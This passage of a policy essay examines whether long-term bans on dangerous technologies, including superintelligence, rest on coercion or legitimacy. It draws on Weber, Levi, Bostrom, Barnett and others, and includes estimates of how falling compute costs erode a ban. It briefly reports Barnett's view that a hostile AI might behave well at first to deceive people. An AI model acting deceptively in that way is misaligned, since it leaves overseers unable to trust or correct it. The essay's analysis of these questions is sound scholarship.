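# Coercion and Legitimacy in Enforcing Long-Term Bans on Dangerous Technologies

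## What do coercion and legitimacy mean in the enforcement of a ban?

A ban on a dangerous technology forbids people to make, hold or use it, with no fixed end date. Most states have agreed by treaty to give up chemical and biological weapons, many have given up landmines, and some forbid human cloning. Some people now want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. A moratorium differs from a ban in that its makers intend it to be temporary, even if no one ever lifts it.

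Suppose a state or group of states adopts a ban meant to last fifty years or more. In that time, knowledge of the technology will probably spread, the cost of making it will probably fall, and nearly everyone who voted for the ban will have left office. Some argue that to keep people from breaking the ban, states must watch and punish would-be violators, which has led to a dispute over whether a lasting ban needs a police state. Others argue that a ban lasts only if people, officials and governments accept it as right.

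Coercion, which the first answer mainly relies on, means securing compliance through detection, punishment, seizure or physical force, or the threat of them. Legitimacy, which the second mainly relies on, is the belief among people subject to a rule that they ought to obey it or the body that made it. Compliance is voluntary when people obey a rule even though they could probably break it without being punished, but the rule is still mandatory. *What Does Voluntary Tax Compliance Mean?* explains that when the American government speaks of voluntary compliance with tax law, it means that taxpayers do what the law requires without direct compulsion. The US Tax Court has called the idea that paying is a matter of choice "arrogant sophistry".

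### Three reasons for obeying

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment (coercion), self-interest, and the belief that one ought to obey (legitimacy).

A person who hands a wallet to a gunman obeys out of fear. Drivers keep to the agreed side of the road mostly out of self-interest, and *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) gives this as an example of a rule whose sole function is coordination. Legitimacy is part of the reason a civil servant comes to the office at a fixed time every day, an example from the German sociologist Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (English edition 1947). Weber thought the official acts partly out of fear of the consequences, but that staying away would usually also offend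 the official's sense of duty.

All three can prevent the same act. A biologist who declines to make a banned pathogen may expect that inspectors would find it, may fear infecting her own household, or may think that nobody should make it.

Coercion is hard to distinguish from self-interest because people weigh gains and losses in both cases. Hurd distinguished them by outcome, with coercion leaving people worse off than they were before and self-interest leading them to the best option available. Hurd also limited coercion to physical power. A broader definition that includes fines and lost licences is more useful for studying bans, because these penalties also require someone to detect the breach and impose the loss. Self-interest then covers the reasons to comply that would remain without enforcement, such as the technology being useless, unprofitable or dangerous to its owner.

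Hurd expected each motive for obeying a rule to produce different behaviour. When people obey mainly out of fear, the authorities spend enormous resources on surveillance and enforcement, and people break the rule when nobody is looking. Punishment also breeds resentment, so each use of force makes people less likely to obey later without it. When people obey out of self-interest, they keep reassessing their options and abandon the rule as soon as another option benefits them more. Legitimacy depends on what Hurd called internalisation, in which people make the rule part of their own idea of what they want, follow it by habit, and have to make an effort to break it. Legitimacy takes more resources than coercion at the start but reduces the need for enforcement later. Hurd added that pure cases are rare, and that many relations that began in coercion later became legitimate.

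Weber ranked the motives for following an order by durability. An order that people follow from expediency is generally much less stable than one they follow by custom, which is in turn less stable than one they regard as binding. If that is right, it favours legitimacy when a ban has to last for generations. But Weber offered this as a general observation, without data, and a few pages earlier he remarked that regularities based on self-interest, such as prices in a free market, are often far more stable than they would be if they were based on a sense of duty. The two remarks are compatible if self-interest keeps behaviour stable only while people's interests stay the same. Self-interest alone could then sustain a ban on something nobody wants, but it would be less reliable for a technology that may become more valuable to a violator.

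Hurd's list of reasons for compliance is incomplete. Thomas (2013), writing on international law, distinguishes legitimacy from habit as well as from coercion and self-interest. People may also comply because they are unable to break the rule. According to *Voluntary Tax Compliance*, researchers like to study tax evasion because every citizen has some opportunity to cheat, whereas in less ordinary settings people may lack the capacity to disobey. Inability, rather than fear of punishment or belief in a ban's legitimacy, explains why most people have never built a nuclear weapon.

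### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standard

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. People who argue over whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually arguing about whether it has the right to rule, not about public opinion.

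Weber's concept of legitimacy is sociological: it concerns whether the people under a rule believe the rule is legitimate, and an observer can report that belief while thinking it wrong. Later in the same book, Weber traced the belief to three sources: the sanctity of old traditions, devotion to an exceptional leader, and trust in the legality of rules and of the officials who act under them. A ban that a parliament or a treaty conference adopts would at first rely on trust in its legality, and after fifty years it might also rely on tradition.

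Philosophers disagree about what the moral standard should be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Locke bases legitimacy on the consent of the governed, Jean-Jacques Rousseau bases it on the democratic justification of the laws, and John Rawls accepts that an institution may be legitimate and still unjust. A ban could meet any of these standards even if few people believe it is legitimate, or meet none of them even if many do. Predicting whether people will obey therefore requires knowing what they believe, but whether they *should* obey depends on the moral standard.

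The two meanings are connected. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the encyclopedia quotes, objected to Weber that power is legitimate when its holders can justify it in terms of their subjects' beliefs, not simply because people believe it is legitimate. On that view, if the people who impose a ban quietly exempt themselves, its legitimacy is doubtful even while polls show support, because the exemption violates a standard most people already hold.

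People can also believe in either the rule itself or the body that made it. Buchanan and Keohane call a reason for obeying "content-independent" when it holds whatever one thinks of the particular rule, as when a member follows a club's rules because she agreed to them. An engineer who considers the dangers of a technology exaggerated may still obey a ban on it out of respect for the legislature. More people will obey as a result, but the ban also comes to depend on the legislature's standing. Moral conviction can also work against a ban, as Hurd noted that it often leads people to break laws that conflict with it.

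In the extreme case, a ban becomes a taboo, a prohibition so widely accepted that most actors do not consider breaking it. Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) applies the word to nuclear weapons. Some American decision-makers once thought it plausible to use them on the battlefield, but she writes that such use has since become "practically unthinkable". Breaking a taboo can still bring sanctions. Weber distinguished law, which a special group of people enforces, from convention, which only general disapproval enforces, and observed that a boycott by one's own circle may hurt more than any legal penalty.

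### Quasi-voluntary compliance

In practice coercion and legitimacy usually operate together. The political scientist Margaret Levi called the most common mixture "quasi-voluntary compliance" in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), a study of how rulers raise taxes. Collecting taxes by force is expensive, and in Levi's account, as *Citizen Compliance* summarises it, rulers rely mostly on quasi-voluntary compliance instead. People act voluntarily in that they choose to pay, but the law still threatens those who refuse. Taxpayers stay willing only as long as others pay too and the state punishes those who do not.

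According to Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, people see a government as trustworthy when it keeps its promises, follows procedures that are fair by the norms of the place and time, and can and will punish free-riders, who enjoy the benefits of a rule but leave the burden of complying to others. Levi distinguishes three sets of beliefs that can lead to the same obedience. People who consider the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate comply only under coercion. Those who consider it trustworthy but not legitimate comply provided they believe it will make free-riders comply. Those who consider it both trustworthy and legitimate comply without coercion or any assurance that others will comply.

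For bans, the middle case is probably the most important. A company that has given up a profitable line of research may be content to stay out of it until it learns that a competitor carried on and got away with it. Punishing the competitor does little to frighten the first company, which was already obeying, but it assures the company that others can't freely take advantage of its restraint. So a ban with a visible inspectorate does not necessarily rest on fear, and a ban with broad support may still collapse if the inspectorate is removed. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes a similar arrangement for tax offices, a pyramid of measures from mild at the bottom to severe at the top, in which a legitimate authority seldom needs the top, although taxpayers know that it exists.

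Levi's work on military service suggests how far beliefs about a government can divide the people under it. During the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in high numbers while French-speaking Canadians resisted. The French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education. They expected orders in a language that not all of them spoke, and they held that the constitution permitted conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. The case fits the theory but cannot settle it, because the two populations differed in more than their opinion of the government and because, as Levi grants, people sometimes disobey only out of venality, laziness or ignorance. The three states of belief are also a conclusion from earlier research rather than the result of a direct test, and Levi calls the difficulty of varying them to see how citizens respond "overwhelming".

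### Whose compliance a long ban needs

Four groups have to comply if a ban is to last: would-be violators, enforcers, other states and the next generation.

Would-be violators are the firms, laboratories, armies and individuals who stand to gain from the technology. Legitimacy may persuade all but a few of them to comply, and how much those few matter depends on the harm they could do. A few illegal distillers do not defeat a ban on alcohol, but if a weapon is dangerous enough, a few people who have it might do all the harm that banning it was meant to prevent.

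Enforcers are the police, inspectors, soldiers and officials who carry out the coercion, and they can take bribes or ignore violations. Weber pointed out that a ruler whose subjects are helpless enough can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards them, but he still needs a reliable staff. Material interest alone makes the staff's loyalty unstable, so Weber thought they must normally believe in the ruler's legitimacy too. Even if a ban relies only on fear to deter violators, its enforcers therefore need some other motive to carry it out.

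A ban is harder to enforce against other states because, as Hurd stressed, the international system has no central power to enforce its rules. A government that might violate a treaty may also be one of its enforcers. Buchanan and Keohane argue that states' support for an institution may be more stable if it rests on moral reasons, since interests change with circumstances and threats are not always credible. They claim only that this is likely, and their argument assumes that governments will act on moral reasons when the stakes are high.

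People born after a ban began never agreed to it, and may never have seen the harm that prompted it. Levi describes a similar problem for American labour unions. Long after union organising peaked, young workers no longer credited unions with the improvements in their standard of living. According to Levi, rules that date from a founding moment or a crisis erode because calm returns, special interests work to change them, or the circumstances in which they were written no longer exist. Levi suspects that legitimacy survives only where parliaments, courts and the media keep debating the principles in public. Unions differ from bans, but the same difficulty applies to bans and may be worse, because a ban that works removes the evidence that it was needed.

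### Measuring whether a ban has worked

The simplest measure of a ban's success is the number of violations, but some violations are hidden. Weber gives the example of a thief, who takes account of the criminal law by acting in secret. A secret weapons programme does the same and is not counted until someone finds it, so a rise in recorded violations may mean only that inspection has improved. How many violations are tolerable also depends on what is banned. A drug ban may achieve much of its purpose despite thousands of violations a year if consumption falls, whereas even one violation may be too many when the ban covers a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

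A law can stay on the books long after people have stopped obeying it, so the number of years a ban has been in force measures its durability but not compliance. Weber treated the validity of an order as a matter of degree. In his view, once evasion of an order has become the rule, it has only limited validity or none.

Neither the number of violations nor a ban's years in force shows what would have happened without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their treaties and that this has taken little enforcement. They deny that this makes enforcement unimportant, because states often comply with treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. A ban on a weapon that no army wants could last for decades without a violation and still have changed nothing. Since nobody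 can observe the world without the ban, researchers have to estimate its effect by comparison, for instance with the years before it, with states that never joined, or with similar technologies that nobody banned.

Even when a ban changes behaviour, we may not know why people obeyed it. Fear, self-interest and belief in the rule all produce the same visible obedience. Hurd asked what it would mean to find that states follow some rule of international law 20, 70 or 98 percent of the time, and answered that almost any such figure could be interpreted in contradictory ways. The reasons for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 are similarly disputed. The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of what would follow. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, considers that explanation wrong or incomplete and argues that a norm against using nuclear weapons was partly responsible, while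 conceding that luck played some part.

Hurd considered several other ways to identify motives for compliance. Officials can explain why they complied, but they have reasons to sound either principled or hard-headed. Rule-breakers' excuses are informative, because a government that insists it stayed within a rule at least professes to accept it. It may also help to see whether other powers defend a rule under attack, though they too could be acting from fear or interest. Hurd chose to work out what the world would look like if a rule rested on each motive alone, and to compare the results with the facts. Hurd admitted that none of these methods is conclusive. But the difficulty of proving that legitimacy is at work does not justify assuming coercion, which is just as hard to prove.

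Changes in enforcement are better evidence of why people comply with a ban than a steady record is. If Hurd is right about the marks of coercion, violations of a ban that rests on fear should jump when policing lapses. If violations stay low after the inspectors leave, people may believe the ban is legitimate, but they may also be acting out of habit, lack the means to violate it, or not have noticed yet that the inspectors are gone.

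## Would a ban lasting for generations need a police state?

A police state watches its whole population closely and punishes people with few legal limits. Since before the present debate about AI, several writers have argued that only such a state, perhaps a worldwide one, could keep people from developing a dangerous technology for generations. They reason that the technology becomes easier to make every decade, so authorities who at first need to watch a few laboratories eventually have to watch everyone.

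### Giving up whole fields of research

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* magazine for the "relinquishment" of dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He feared these fields more than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which governments had developed largely in their own laboratories, because companies were pursuing the newer fields for profit, the resulting products might copy themselves, and knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction. He judged defensive shields and escape into space inadequate, and concluded that the only realistic course was to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

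Joy wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories, though he did not propose a police state. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strict ethical code like the Hippocratic oath. His plan therefore relied partly on coercion and partly on legitimacy among the people best able to break the ban.

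The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that abandoning broad fields would deny treatments to the sick and be economic suicide for any country that tried it. It would also push the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of Congress that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts, so giving it up would mean giving up essentially all technology, which would take a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". He extended the claim to genetics and robotics in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004).

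How much policing a ban needs depends on how broad it is. A government would have to police most of industry to forbid all miniaturisation, but not to forbid a particular kind of self-copying machine. Kurzweil accepted this and favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to replicate in the natural environment. Even so, he wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance to back it up.

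### People whom no punishment deters

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what it would take to control a technology so destructive that society could not tolerate even rare misuse. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

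Three features define the default condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. And human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different kinds of control.

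| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the harm | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make from glass, metal and a battery | A few individuals or small groups | Preventive policing in every country, with global governance to make reluctant states take part |
| Type-2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Powerful states with a reason to attack | Global governance |
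| Type-2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Very many people, each doing slight damage | Global governance; penalties after the fact usually suffice |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who believe the benefits exceed the costs | More caution, if others do not rush in afterwards |

The case for a police state comes mainly from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Criminal law normally relies on deterrence, but some people are willing to die or go to prison to cause destruction. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them could destroy a city, catching them afterwards would be too late to save the victims.

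Milder measures also fail against such a technology. Censors can suppress a discovery, but someone else will make it again. Governments can restrict uranium, but not materials as common as glass and metal. Persuasion does little, because one remaining fanatic may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophe would take one willing person or thousands. That leaves preventive policing, in which the state watches people closely enough to stop anyone who begins to prepare an attack.

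Bostrom illustrated this with a scenario he called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 figure is hypothetical, but the calculation suggests that money might not be the main obstacle.

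Bostrom wrote that he would say "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of such policing and of global governance, partly because people already know them well. He later named several, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a bad ideology might permanently capture a world government, but he did not weigh them against the benefits. The paper gives a reason to build these powers but leaves open whether anyone should, all things considered.

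The policing Bostrom describes is supposed to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, so the ban itself would have overwhelming support. But his hypothesis does not require the enforcing power to use fully legitimate means, and in theory a single dominant superpower could impose the scheme on everyone else. He expects the public to support extreme surveillance once a few great cities have been destroyed, but fears that the will to adopt it may never appear if the danger is less obvious. Because there might be only days of warning and the system would take years to build, he considers building it in advance and leaving it largely unused. People would then have to trust their governments not to switch it on for other purposes.

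This reasoning applies in full only when people could break the ban with ordinary materials and even a few violations would be catastrophic. For less extreme cases, Bostrom himself recommends narrower controls. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone else, so that fewer people would own the machines. Screening laboratory staff could also delay misuse while a technology still needs specialist skills.

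### The rewards of breaking a ban on AI

People with no wish to destroy anything could still break a ban on AI for profit. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that advanced AI, meaning systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work, would be so profitable that an indefinite ban could probably survive only under a world government. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict such AI for more than a decade with no fixed end.

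His argument begins with the gain from defecting. AI that substitutes for human workers would in effect multiply a country's labour force, and Barnett thought that a country which broke the agreement might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He compared this to the temptation to become a tax haven. Governments have a common interest in taxing capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others, and repeated international efforts have not eliminated tax havens. He reasoned that if states cannot stop one another from defecting on tax, they are unlikely to do so when the gain is much larger.

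Barnett used an estimate of how much computing the human brain does to argue that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Once someone had trained the system, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. A commenter objected that this assumes AI can learn as efficiently as people do. Barnett replied that he had said only "eventually", and that the human genome is too small to contain much knowledge that a machine could not match.

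At first a ban would have to restrain a few governments and companies, but later almost anyone with some money and a computer. Barnett added that researchers improve AI methods in small experiments and share them online, so stopping that progress would mean policing what people ordinarily consider free speech. He concluded that "plausibly the only way" to sustain a ban for more than a few decades was a global police state, possibly after wars against countries that refused to join. He called the conclusion uncertain, and said he would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent.

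The tax-haven comparison is weaker than it looks, because a tax haven runs little risk of destroying itself. One commenter pointed out that dictators would not want to lose power to a superintelligence, which makes the technology more like a biological weapon. Another argued that a country that grew rich from AI without disaster would have shown how to build it safely, removing the reason for the ban. Barnett answered that countries keep burning fossil fuels although they acknowledge the danger, and that a single successful defector is enough to defeat the ban. He also doubted that everyone would ever agree on the danger, since even a hostile AI might behave well at first to deceive people.

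Which side is right depends on what governments believe. Those that expect a catastrophe have a selfish reason to comply even without inspectors, while those that expect riches will have to be deterred or persuaded. Governments also do not decide independently. One commenter supposed that ten powers would each have to agree and gave each a 20 percent chance, which makes the chance that all of them agree about one in ten million if they decide independently. Another replied that the decisions would be closely linked, because every government can see the same evidence and few want something powerful that they cannot control.

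### How quickly falling costs would cancel a ban

Barnett supposed that an international ban raised the price of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its old level. He then noted that the price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945, so that about a decade of progress would undo the increase. The time can be worked out from three numbers. If a ban multiplies the price by F, hardware prices halve every h years, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every a years, then the cost returns to its old level after

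T = log₂F ÷ (1/h + 1/a) years.

If prices halve every 2.5 years and methods don't improve, cancelling an elevenfold increase takes 3.46 halvings, or about 8.6 years. Barnett also cited an estimate that the compute needed for image-recognition programs halved every nine months. If methods also improve at that rate, the time falls to about two years.

Those rates describe the years before 2023, and newer estimates are mostly faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* had found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that, for AI chips, it grew about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

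Progress in methods is harder to measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for language models, under which the compute needed falls three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for a tenfold fall or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how fast later developers can match an ability that someone has already reached, the rate that matters for violators who copy. A commenter on the post objected that a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute produced most of the result, and the author forecast a lower rate, 20-fold,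 for the following year.

| Performance per dollar | Compute needed for a given ability | Years to cancel an elevenfold price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | Stays the same | 8.6 |
| Doubles every 2.5 years | Halves every 9 months | 2.0 |
| Grows 49 percent a year | Stays the same | 6.0 |
| Grows 49 percent a year | Falls threefold a year | 1.6 |
| Grows 49 percent a year | Falls tenfold a year | 0.9 |

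At any of these rates, a higher price alone would not sustain a ban for a generation. For an elevenfold increase in the cost of reaching a given ability to last fifty years, that cost could halve no more than once every 14.5 years. If chips improve by 49 percent a year and methods threefold, it halves roughly every five and a half months, so the ban would have to slow progress about thirtyfold. But when the cost returns to its old level, only those who could have afforded AI before the ban can afford it again. Further progress is needed before everyone can.

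### Would progress continue under a ban?

The calculation assumes that hardware and methods keep improving as if there were no ban. A commenter on Barnett's essay questioned this because a tenfold price rise would discourage companies from developing the hardware at all. Chips have become cheaper because firms expected large sales and spent heavily on the next generation.

The same may be true of methods. Barnett thought that small-scale work sustains most algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that important advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a 2025 paper's finding that most of the apparent gain in training efficiency came from a few methods whose advantage depends on the amount of compute. If so, a ban on very large training runs would also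 slow the research that makes smaller ones dangerous. Similarly, in the theoretical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, made a broader version of this reply in October 2023. He argued that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Innovation needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and most of it happens in a few cities. When regulation destroys one of these clusters, the work typically does not just move abroad, and countries that flout international rules seldom attract innovators. Copying is easier because the design already exists and its uses are clear. Heninger therefore expected algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under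 a long ban, as money and talent moved to other industries, whereas Kurzweil had predicted that banned research would continue unimpeded underground.

Heninger also doubted that governments would feel the temptation Barnett described. Policymakers are told that AI will make their country immensely rich, he argued, but they don't know that it will, and promoters of other technologies make similar claims. He offered precedents, such as the long stall in American nuclear power, to show that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on as before.

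His argument is strongest for an AI that nobody has built yet and that only a very large project could build. It is weaker once the relevant knowledge is public. Heninger conceded that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that a finished system is easy to transmit because it is software. If manufacturers also kept improving general-purpose chips for games and scientific work at the old pace, the improvements would cancel out an elevenfold price rise in under nine years, even if every AI researcher had stopped working. A ban would then have to limit hardware development too, or control large concentrations of chips directly. One commenter favoured starting with the large concentrations and expected individual consumers to notice nothing for a long time.

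The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, took a position between these two. He thought regulators could plausibly control supercomputers within their own countries, but that people would eventually be able to train advanced AI on a laptop. An online forecasting tool at the time gave 2040 as the arrival date for transformative AI, and the latest date he could get from it by severely restricting everyone's compute was 2070.

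### Tyranny, failure or a taboo

Even if a permanent ban needed a police state to succeed, attempting the ban would not necessarily create one. The AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote in 2023 that the global government needed to enforce a worldwide AI ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe itself. She did not make the case for this herself but referred readers to Barnett. Alexander reports that in the discussion that followed, Belrose said that most such treaties fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, another participant, replied that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none so far has led to global tyranny.

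Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship "silly". He expected that states would not sign the treaty or that the treaty would not work. He thought many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops or required their country to give up sovereignty. A commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that people and states would almost certainly abandon the ban before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the last century.

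Existing autocracies show that governments can impose intense control on large populations, but not that rival powers would submit to a common authority for the sake of an AI ban. The treaties Manheim cites have not produced tyranny, but few of them had to suppress something that was growing cheaper every year and promised great wealth. If support for a ban depends on its burdening ordinary people little, rising enforcement is more likely to make the ban collapse than to produce a police state.

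A taboo might make the surveillance unnecessary. One commenter argued that the world has avoided human cloning without a global police state, and predicted that a similar taboo would form around human-level AI once people accepted that it would probably kill them. Barnett conceded that a taboo could halt AI for many decades without a world government, but thought this improbable. Well-funded companies are already trying to build human-level AI, the likely payoff is much greater than that of cloning, and few people feel disgust at a chatbot. The chips used for AI also run video games, so the taboo would have to extend to things that most people consider harmless.

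Another commenter imagined learning that in 2230 AI had hardly advanced since 2030, and first guessed that the cause was strong norms combined with treaties and monitoring of specialised hardware, rather than a police state. But this would require a reliable way to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing. Without one, inspectors enforcing even a popular ban might have to examine a great deal of innocent activity.

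### How long the ban has to last

Heninger's precedents mostly cover about fifty years, which he considered useful evidence about a ban lasting a century but very little evidence about one lasting a thousand years. He argued that an institution survives over the longer period only if its founders make it last a generation and then convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. This applies to a police state too, because it will not maintain itself if not even its elite believes in it. He therefore expected an institution with less force that was better at persuading people to believe in it to last longer.

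Heninger did not test this model of how institutions endure against a sample of institutions. It is consistent with Weber's point that rulers who can ignore their subjects' beliefs still need a staff that believes in their rule. However, it shows only that force alone is not enough over many generations. A ban might need both an elite that believes in it and close surveillance of everyone else, and a police state that controls the schools can use them to convince the young.

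Some of the best-known advocates of banning superintelligence do not want the ban to last for generations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to frontier AI development in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they say that it cannot, because researchers would probably find much more efficient AI methods in time, perhaps by studying existing models, or a rogue actor would get round the ban. They guess that holding humanity at its present level forever would require "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", and they would consider it a poor choice even if it did not.

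They largely agree with Barnett about permanence, but they want a ban of several decades, during which biotechnology could make human researchers intelligent enough to build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. The ban would end when researchers reach that level, instead of on a set date. Barnett doubted that such restrictions would end when intended, because nobody can prove that an advanced AI is safe, and people who want to protect their jobs or the status quo would press for an extension. The opposite danger is that cheaper computing undermines the ban before the biotechnology is ready. The government of the day would then have to choose between much harsher enforcement and letting the ban lapse.

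## What can coercion achieve without legitimacy, and legitimacy without coercion?

Coercion and belief in a rule can each prevent the same violation, so more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Suppose that someone who is able to break a ban weighs the gain against the losses. That person will break it if

B > pF + m

where B is the gain from the violation, p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, F is the penalty, and m is the reluctance that comes from believing in the rule. B, F and m are all in the same units. The comparison of B with pF belongs to an economic approach to crime that Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, credit largely to the economist Gary Becker's work of 1968.

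If B is 100 and F is 1,000, a person who doesn't believe in the rule at all (m = 0) will comply only if the probability of punishment is at least 10 percent. For someone whose reluctance is worth 60, 4 percent is enough. Someone whose reluctance is worth 100 or more will comply without any enforcement.

Coercion is limited here because p cannot exceed 1, so the expected penalty can never exceed F. If the gain is 10,000 and the heaviest penalty a state can impose is worth 1,000, even certain punishment won't deter a person with no reluctance. But this assumes that violators keep the gain when caught. If the authorities also seize it, the condition for violating becomes (1 − p)B > pF + m, and a 91 percent chance of detection is enough to deter that person. For a technology as lucrative as Barnett expects advanced AI to be, shutting down an illegal project before it pays may therefore matter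 more than the size of the fine. No penalty deters Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", with or without seizure.

Enforcement may also change m, lowering it if people resent being watched or raising it if they are reassured that others are complying too. With a penalty of 1,000, a 4 percent chance of punishment only just deters the person with a reluctance of 60. Doubling that chance to 8 percent raises the threat from 40 to 80. But if the crackdown also cuts the person's reluctance to 10, the total falls from 100 to 90, and the person now breaks the ban. Each extra percentage point of detection adds 10 to the threat, so it backfires if it lowers reluctance by more than 10.

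### The people who carry out the threat

A legislature can set the penalty, but the probability of punishment depends on whether inspectors inspect, police make arrests and judges convict. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wondered how a few people govern so many, when the many are always physically stronger. He concluded that rulers depend on opinion alone, even under the most despotic and military governments. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

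Hume considered fear a secondary support for government. A tyrant can physically overpower only a few people himself, so people fear him mainly because they expect others to carry out his orders. Beyond that, his power rests on people's own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Officials may therefore keep enforcing a ban that few of them believe in, as long as each supposes that the rest do. Such enforcement could collapse quickly once officials discover how many colleagues share their doubts.

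Enforcers weigh the same things as people who might break a ban. An inspector offered a bribe compares it with the risk of punishment and his own reluctance to take it. The state can appoint a second inspectorate to watch the first, but someone then has to watch the second, so eventually somebody has to do the job for a reason other than fear of punishment. Weber drew a similar conclusion about a ruler's staff.

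However, Hume's "opinion" covers more than legitimacy. It includes what he called opinion of interest, the sense that government in general is useful and that the existing one is as good as any that could easily replace it. Guards who hold this opinion may enforce a ban they consider pointless. Hume's argument therefore shows only that some people, including those who control the force, must support the government for reasons other than fear. It doesn't show that the population, or even the enforcers, must accept a ban. Automated enforcement might reduce how many willing supporters a government needs.

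### When people stop reporting violations

Officials discover few violations on their own. In 2014 data on workplace fraud cited by Acemoglu and Jackson, tips accounted for 42.2 percent of initial detections, management reviews for 16 percent, and law enforcement agencies for only 2.2 percent. A ban that ordinary people won't help enforce may therefore detect a much smaller share of violations than its budget suggests.

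Acemoglu and Jackson built a mathematical model of this. Each person has a preferred level of some harmful behaviour, such as tax evasion, and the law sets a maximum. People choose their level and are then paired at random. Both partners do worse the more their behaviour differs, as when a business that declares all its sales deals with one that hides half of them. Officials detect some violations themselves. If they miss one, the partner can report it, and the violator then has to pay a fine and reduce the behaviour to the legal limit. Only people who obey the law can report, because an investigation would expose the informant's own offences.

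The probability of detection then depends on how many people obey. If officials on their own detect a share e of violations, and a share q of possible partners obey the law and report those who don't, then

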